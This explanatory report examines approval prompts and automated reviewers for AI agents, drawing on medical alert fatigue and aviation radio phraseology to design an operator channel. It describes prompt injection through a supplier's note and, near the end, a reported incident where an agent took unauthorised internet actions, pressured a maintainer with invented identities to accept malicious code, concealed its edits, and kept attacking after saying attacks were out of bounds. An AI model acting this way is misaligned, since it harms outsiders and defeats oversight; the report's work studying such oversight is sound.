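The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in manual mode the agent can read and search files freely but needs approval to run a command or modify a file. The operator can approve or deny the request, or turn off prompts for commands of that type. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching most individual and team users to an automated reviewer.

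Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some show only a question such as "Allow this action?" Products that show more, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly do so for file edits or whole plans.

Operators often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to something the operator has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice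 rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains raw invoice rows.

### How often and how quickly people approve

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts when Anthropic first described its automated reviewer, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a rate of 97%. Most commands are safe, so these figures do not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented. By the entropy formula, an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, while the answer to a plan carries up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much, although both prompts offer the same choice.

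Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which they cannot convey with a "deny" button.

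In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 people had used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

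Published decision times come from experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages.

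### Catching one dangerous command

Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

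The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real operators. The people who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest. And Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Even if real operators were three times as attentive, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

Operators may have sensible reasons to pay less attention to prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 8 seconds to read. An operator would then spend about 2.2 hours reading prompts for every dangerous command. An operator who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would read for more than 16 hours for each one caught, and an operator who catches 5% would read for more than 44 hours.

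### Drug alerts and security warnings

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar problem. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Across 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

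Many overrides are correct, for example when the patient has tolerated the drug before. Across the 23 studies, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were judged appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore does not measure how many mistakes people make.

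Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations for high override rates. Clinicians might be overloaded by too many uninformative alerts, or they might grow numb to an alert after seeing it for months. The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, the paper cites another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so familiarity may matter for some messages.

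Hossain and colleagues cite research on computer security which found that few people read the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs look like boilerplate they have seen before. They also cite evidence that how well security warnings work depends strongly on their design.

### Which changes to the message helped

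Removing unimportant alerts seems to help in hospitals. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened their drug-interaction alerts for importance, and clinicians accepted 40% of them, compared with fewer than 1% of drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' data. The two sets of alerts differed in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. When software automatically allowed eight harmless actions, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they had to approve everything. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 67% partly reflects selection, because anyone who had chosen "never"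 saw no prompt. A session of 18 actions may also be too short for fatigue to set in, in which case there would be little fatigue for fewer prompts to reduce.

Making serious alerts look different has stronger but less certain support. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and co-authors' comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug interaction alerts where the system sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% where it did not. The 100% rate may mean that the sorted system did not let clinicians override these alerts, in which case the result would be evidence for blocking overrides rather than for drawing clinicians' attention.

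Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert has done little to reduce overrides. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of hospital allergy alerts in which nearly every system required a reason, yet the override rate was 97%. Clinicians can satisfy such a rule with a stock phrase. In the 2023 allergy data, three standard reasons accounted for 87% of overrides, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

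Involving another person makes it harder to override an alert by reflex. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to phone or visit a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts, but they knew the danger when they did. Abu Esba and colleagues introduced a second prescriber's signature only for severe allergies, which keeps the extra work rare, but they had no results to report yet.

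The best evidence on approval prompts for AI agents is about what the prompts show. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and asked them to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
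| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last design showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The gain from this reorganisation could be due to chance, but the overall fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is large. People took about twice as long over each decision, though, and nobody made more than 12 that were scored. An operator who faced hundreds might stop reading the longer prompt too.

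### Protection or habit

Advocates of a narrow channel can point to Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored them, along with the outputs of the agent's tools, the reviewer missed more actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

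The final version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Silencing the agent does not resolve this kind of ambiguity in the operator's own instructions.

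Unlike an automated reviewer, which does not get bored, a person shown a bare command may soon approve by reflex. In a related objection, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) that someone who must approve every output becomes a step in the process, and that this step provides no oversight when approval is routine.

This objection is sound, but it does not show that agents should be allowed to argue. The evidence points to repetition and a lack of useful information as the problems. Hossain and colleagues improved people's decisions by using a separate monitor's record of what the agent had done, without adding any text by the agent. The high rejection rate for plans is weaker support for free text than it looks, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another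 approach. A company can therefore restrict what the agent writes and still show the operator more information.

### What overseers ask for

People who oversee AI systems do not usually ask for fewer words. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Many checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make or to focus on borderline cases. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and communicate with colleagues and the AI.

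The last wish is hard to reconcile with a restricted channel. A conversational AI might make the work less monotonous, but it could also bias the overseer's judgement of the AI. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues cite research on the risks of turning to AI to meet social needs, and argue that overseers' judgement needs to be at least partly independent of the system.

Their own study suggests that colleagues can meet part of the need. For three months, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and never seeing whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and they valued the sense of community they got from a feature for sharing cases. But they still doubted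 whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot fix this if overseers never learn what their interventions achieve.

### Asking for a decision

A prompt calls only for assent if one answer is nearly always right and the operator can give it without reading the prompt, and for a decision if the right answer depends on the details. The classifications below are inferences from the evidence on prompts and alerts, because nobody has tested these designs at a company like the online shop.

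| Prompt for proposal 4412 | Decision or assent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE, answered with APPROVE or HOLD | Mostly assent | APPROVE will usually be right, and takes one click |
| APPROVE with a reason from a menu | Assent | The operator can pick the same reason every time |
| APPROVE ALL SIMILAR | A decision once, then nothing | The operator never sees later changes |
| Choice of NOW, AFTER MONTH END or HOLD | Decision | The operator has to consider timing |
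| The same choice, with the effects on other services displayed | Decision | The operator also has the facts that the choice depends on |
| Approval by a second operator | Depends on the second operator | A colleague who trusts the first approval adds only another click |

For the failed payments, the shop's own software could display the old limit of 30 seconds, the new one of 120, and a notice that the reporting service shares the connections. The operator would then choose when to apply the change, with no answer selected in advance. The software should supply the options from a fixed list, because an agent that wrote them could leave out the safest one or make the one it prefers look like a compromise. The software should also show related changes from recent days, in case several harmless approvals together give the agent access that nobody meant to grant.

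HOLD could also be more informative. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes rejecting an AI's decision from modifying it for the current case or changing the rules for future cases. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend separating refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. The shop could therefore add CHANGE VALUE, with a number, and NEVER, with an action and a target. Operators could then correct the agent without free text, though they could not explain their corrections.

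The shop could keep such prompts rare by letting routine changes through under standing rules. Each rule should name an action, a component and a range of values, because a rule that covered every change marked LOW would let the agent exempt itself from review. People seem willing to set limits like these if the interface makes it easy. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a tool designed for that purpose as with ordinary prompts.

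The shop could also borrow Anthropic's test and occasionally insert a harmless fake proposal that the operator ought to hold. Telling operators afterwards whether they caught it would give them some of the feedback the tutors lacked. The company could also use the fake proposals to measure how often its operators catch them, which it could not work out from the number of proposals they approve.

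## Accidents, incidents and surveys

Accident investigations, surveys and voluntary reports cover some of the emergencies and deception that recordings of routine traffic miss. They cannot be used to calculate error rates, because nobody knows how many similar situations ended well. However, investigators can often establish exactly what people said when their choice of words mattered most.

### Tenerife, 1977

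In the deadliest accident in aviation history, a pilot used a phrase that the controller understood differently from how he meant it. On 27 March 1977, a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria forced many flights to divert to Los Rodeos airport on neighbouring Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway. A KLM Boeing 747 had reached the far end and turned around for take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing towards it. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the control tower.

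A departing crew needs a route clearance, which sets where to fly after take-off, and a separate take-off clearance before starting to roll. According to the transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, KLM's co-pilot told the controller that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for clearance. The controller gave only the route clearance, though it included the words "right turn after takeoff". The co-pilot read it back and added that they were "now at takeoff". The captain began the take-off while the co-pilot was still speaking.

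The controller thought the KLM crew's phrase "at takeoff" meant that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and answered "Okay". Two seconds later, the controller told KLM to stand by for takeoff. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a shrill noise over both for almost four seconds. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them realised that "at takeoff" meant the aircraft was already moving.

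The Spanish *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists "inadequate language" as a contributing factor. The fundamental cause was the conduct of the KLM captain, who took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, and did not stop on hearing that Pan Am was still on the runway. Worsening visibility and strict new Dutch limits on working hours had put the captain under pressure to leave. The Pan Am crew had also passed the exit they were supposed to take, but the investigators considered this less relevant because the crew never reported the runway clear.

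The ambiguous phrase therefore kept the controller from noticing the takeoff, but did not cause the captain to begin it. The aircraft collided 29 seconds after the controller's "Okay", killing 583 people. A clear "we are taking off" would have given the controller most of that time to order the crew to stop.

About 13 seconds before the collision, KLM's flight engineer came close to preventing the accident by asking in plain language, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain replied with an emphatic "Oh, yes". A different radio vocabulary would not have changed the captain's great prestige, which the investigators suggested may have kept the other two from objecting further.

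International phraseology now reserves the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance. At other times, pilots and controllers say "departure". The online shop could reserve the word "approve" for the operator's decision, so an agent could never report a change as "approved by tests". Its software should treat a lost or garbled reply as HOLD, because an operator's objection might fail to arrive, just as the controller's did.

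### Avianca 52, 1990

Avianca flight 52 ran out of fuel near New York after its crew had told controllers about the shortage several times without declaring an emergency. The FAA's *Boeing 707-321B* reports that bad weather on 25 January 1990 kept the flight in holding patterns for a total of 1 hour and 17 minutes. During the third hold, the crew said they could wait only five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport. They then abandoned a first attempt to land at Kennedy airport. All four engines lost power before the crew could complete a second attempt, and 73 of the 158 people on board died.

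During that last hold, the first officer had told a controller, "I think we need priority." When the controllers passed the flight on, they told the next controller about the five-minute limit but didn't pass on the news about Boston. After the failed landing, the captain told the first officer to say that they had an emergency. The first officer instead told the tower that they would try again and that "we're running out of fuel", as quoted in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Safety Recommendation* (1990). When the captain asked whether the controllers knew about the emergency, the first officer said yes. When a controller later proposed a 15-mile detour before the next approach and asked whether the crew had enough fuel for it, the first officer answered, "I guess so."

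The word "emergency" would have obliged controllers to put the flight ahead of the others, but with "priority" they had to judge how serious the problem was. The captain believed the first officer had delivered the message and so did not notice the difference.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate the emergency before it ran out. The crew also failed to use the airline's dispatch service for help during the flight. According to a case study by Albright (2016), the NTSB also criticised the FAA's traffic management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel. Pilots could declare an emergency but had no agreed way to describe the stages before one. Since 2012, international rules have distinguished "minimum fuel", which means any further delay could use up part of the final reserve, from "Mayday fuel", which means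 the crew already expect to land with less than that reserve.

Adding an emergency word to an AI agent's message set would be riskier. If EMERGENCY made operators approve changes faster, a manipulative agent could use it in place of the ten-minute deadline in the shop's free-text proposal. The shop could instead have the message summon a second operator and start a safe response it had chosen in advance, such as switching to a backup payment service. The agent could then still get help quickly in a real emergency but would gain little from a false alarm.

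### When no standard phrase fits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, requires pilots and controllers to use standard phrases where they exist and allows plain language only when no phrase serves the purpose. Because any flight can require plain language, ICAO also requires those who work on international routes to pass a test of general speaking and listening skills. A designer who copied only the list of phrases would leave out this test.

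The 2009 ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in New York's Hudson River, which everyone on board survived, shows the rule working under extreme time pressure. The captain called "Mayday", but the controller was transmitting at the same moment and did not hear it. The controller still understood the emergency because the captain went on to say that the aircraft had hit birds, had lost thrust in both engines and was turning back. The captain also got the flight number wrong, with no serious consequence. When the controller offered a runway, the captain gave the standard reply "unable". He then said "We're gonna be in the Hudson", because no standard phrase covered what was about to happen.

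At Tenerife, an improvised phrase replaced a clear report of what the aircraft was doing, and at O'Hare in 2010, a controller's polite suggestion delayed an urgent instruction. Plain language seems to work best when speakers use it to describe a situation and still give instructions in standard words.

How well crews cope also depends on whether anyone foresaw the problem. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reviewed 107 emergencies from a voluntary reporting system. Crews handled well most of the emergencies that matched their procedures, but fewer than one in ten of the others. The comparison covers how crews handled each emergency overall, not the language they used, and unforeseen problems may be harder anyway. Still, a message set, like a checklist, is likely to work less well in situations its designers did not foresee.

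The shop's plain-language fallback differs from aviation's in several ways.

| Feature | Aviation radio | The shop's NO FIT message |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start using plain language | Either side, without asking | Only the agent, if the operator agrees |
| What remains fixed | Call signs, distress words and readbacks of instructions | Whatever the company specifies |
| Who else hears it | Other crews on the frequency | Nobody, unless the company adds a reader |
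| Shared goal | Both sides want a safe flight | The agent may want to mislead |

Operators should also be able to open the fallback, because they need to ask about risks the message set does not cover. Requiring the agent to get the operator's consent before opening the fallback provides some protection, but an operator who sees only NO FIT has little basis for refusing.

A better safeguard would be to let the agent explain a change in plain language but still require a PROPOSE message and an approval to authorise it. The agent could then describe the untested reporting service in its own words. As with the agent's private reasoning, the company could give the explanation to a second person, who could hold the change or add a fixed warning to it but could not approve it. Aviation has never needed such precautions, so its record cannot show whether they would work.

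### The IATA survey

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, worked with pilots' and controllers' federations on a survey about non-standard phrases. *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (Said, 2011) reports answers from 2,070 airline pilots and 568 controllers. Of the pilots, 44% encountered such phrases at least once per flight, another 38% about once in ten flights, and 6% never. Most controllers encountered them at least once a day, according to *Putting It Into Words* (Werfelman, 2012).

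A small deviation in wording can change a message. Pilots warned that "cleared to seven thousand" can sound like "cleared two-seven thousand", a difference of 20,000 feet. They also objected to long instructions delivered too quickly and to controllers who did not seem to listen to readbacks. Controllers complained most about pilots who gave incomplete readbacks or left out their call signs. Each group noticed the other's lapses, which is a reason not to rely on either to judge who makes more mistakes.

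The specific practice pilots complained about most often was local crews speaking to controllers in another language, rather than a problem with phraseology. Pilots disliked it because they could no longer follow what nearby aircraft were doing.

Data-link messages caused less trouble, with only 13% of pilots complaining about them, most often about the number and length of free-text messages, unknown abbreviations and non-standard wording. Even a system built around a preset list can therefore accumulate free text, which is another reason for the shop to review every NO FIT message.

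North America was named by 27% of pilots as the region where they most often met non-standard phrases, and Europe by 22%. But pilots tend to name the region where they fly most, and 83% of those who named Europe were based there. Among pilots based outside the region they named, 317 named North America and 75 named Europe. This makes the criticism of North America more credible, but Said did not measure how many flights each group made to each region, so the comparison does not show how often pilots met non-standard phrases per flight.

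The respondents also chose to take part, and people who had experienced a frightening misunderstanding may have been more willing to do so. All of them had to rely on memory. Few people responded from some regions where English is not the main language, so the organisers translated the pilot survey into Russian and Chinese. The results are good evidence that working pilots are familiar with departures from the rules, but weak evidence of how often these departures cause danger. In recorded traffic, only a small share of readback errors involved non-standard wording.

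### Voluntary incident reports

The survey also helps explain what is missing from incident databases. Only 1% of pilots said they reported every use of non-standard phraseology to their company. Another 57% reported it only when it affected safety, and 42% never reported it. Werfelman gives similar figures for controllers, 2% of whom reported every event and 35% of whom reported none.

Selective reporting can badly distort the apparent risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 harmless deviations and ten dangerous ones in a year, and staff report 1% of the harmless ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. The company will receive ten reports of harmless deviations and six of dangerous ones. Dangerous deviations will make up 37.5% of those reported, but only about 1% of all deviations. Four of the ten dangerous deviations will also go unreported.

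The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, is the largest collection of voluntary reports in aviation. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of incidents, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. This encourages people to report mistakes that might get them into trouble, so the database probably overrepresents those mistakes and underrepresents ones that nobody else noticed. NASA warns that the number of reports does not measure how often incidents happen.

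The reports are still useful for finding types of failure that a designer may have overlooked. In a 1981 NASA study, Grayson and Billings classified more than 5,000 communication problems from the system's early years. In over a third, nobody had sent the necessary message, while ambiguous phraseology accounted for about a tenth. Selection affects both shares, but the comparison suggests that a company should not put all its effort into perfecting wording. The required field for untested effects addresses missing messages more directly than a better definition of APPROVE would.

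The shop has an advantage over airlines because its software can record every message without relying on anyone to report it. Logs would still not show when an operator misunderstood a proposal and approved it anyway. The company would need both complete records and a way for operators to report confusion without fear of punishment.

### Correct words from the wrong person

Reports of honest mistakes reveal little about deception, but people have deliberately used standard phraseology to deceive pilots. Ordinary aviation radio has no technical check on who is speaking, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can pose as a controller. In 2016, a man near Melbourne made a series of false transmissions to aircraft. In one, he posed as a controller and told the crew of a Virgin Australia flight to abandon their landing. They climbed away and later landed safely. He pleaded guilty and went to prison.

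A restricted vocabulary can make this kind of fraud easier, because standard phrases are public and deliberately impersonal. An unusual turn of phrase might expose an impostor in ordinary conversation, but an impostor who has learned the phraseology sounds like every other controller. A readback does not help either, since the impostor can confirm it. Pilots can notice a strange voice or an instruction that does not fit the traffic, and can contact another controller if they become suspicious, but these defences do not depend on the fixed language.

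Armed forces deal with this problem by asking an unknown caller for a reply that only someone with the current codes can give. An operator channel needs a similar check in both directions. If an agent or an outsider can send "APPROVE 4412" through the channel, a strict message set won't block it, because the operator's own approval uses the same words. The shop should tie each approval to a login or a physical security key that the agent cannot use. Each proposal should also come from a verified agent account, so that one system cannot pose as two independent ones.

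Identity checks can prove that an approval came from the right account, but the operator may still have been tricked into giving it. They also don't prevent a genuine agent from sending a false report under its own name.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent used false identities against someone who had no part in its work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

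In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team discovered the activity after noticing unusual network traffic.

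The model used deception while trying to complete its assigned task, though nobody had told it to. It communicated through the same public channels that volunteer programmers use. Restricting the vocabulary of its messages to the institute's staff would not have protected the maintainer, who was not its operator and had never agreed to use a restricted channel.

For the shop, this means that the agent should need permission to send emails, post public comments or message suppliers. Otherwise, an agent that could send its operator only PROPOSE might still persuade the Dublin team in an ordinary chat, and a colleague there might then pass its arguments on to the operator. In response to the incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. These measures limit what an agent can do to outsiders, whatever language it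 uses with its operator.

A follow-up investigation is also a reason to be careful with simple questions and answers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They added to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials.

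The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It continued to attack in three of 25 trials. Operators would normally put such an instruction in a direct message, which a model might give more weight than a summary. But the result suggests that an agent could give an operator a correct answer through a restricted channel and still do the opposite. A STOP command should therefore make software cut off the agent's access, without relying on the agent to comply.

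Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions, though it was smaller in several of them and depended partly on the wording of the question. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not continue the attack in these trials. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this was because it behaved better or because it was more likely to recognise a test.

The original incident also took place under unusual conditions. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, frequently for reasons the evidence did not support. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or estimate how likely such behaviour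 would be in ordinary use.

The case also does not show that the model tried to manipulate its own operators. Nor is it evidence that the model's pressure was persuasive, since the maintainer rejected the code. The institute did not compare free text with a restricted channel, so the incident does not give a value for *M*.
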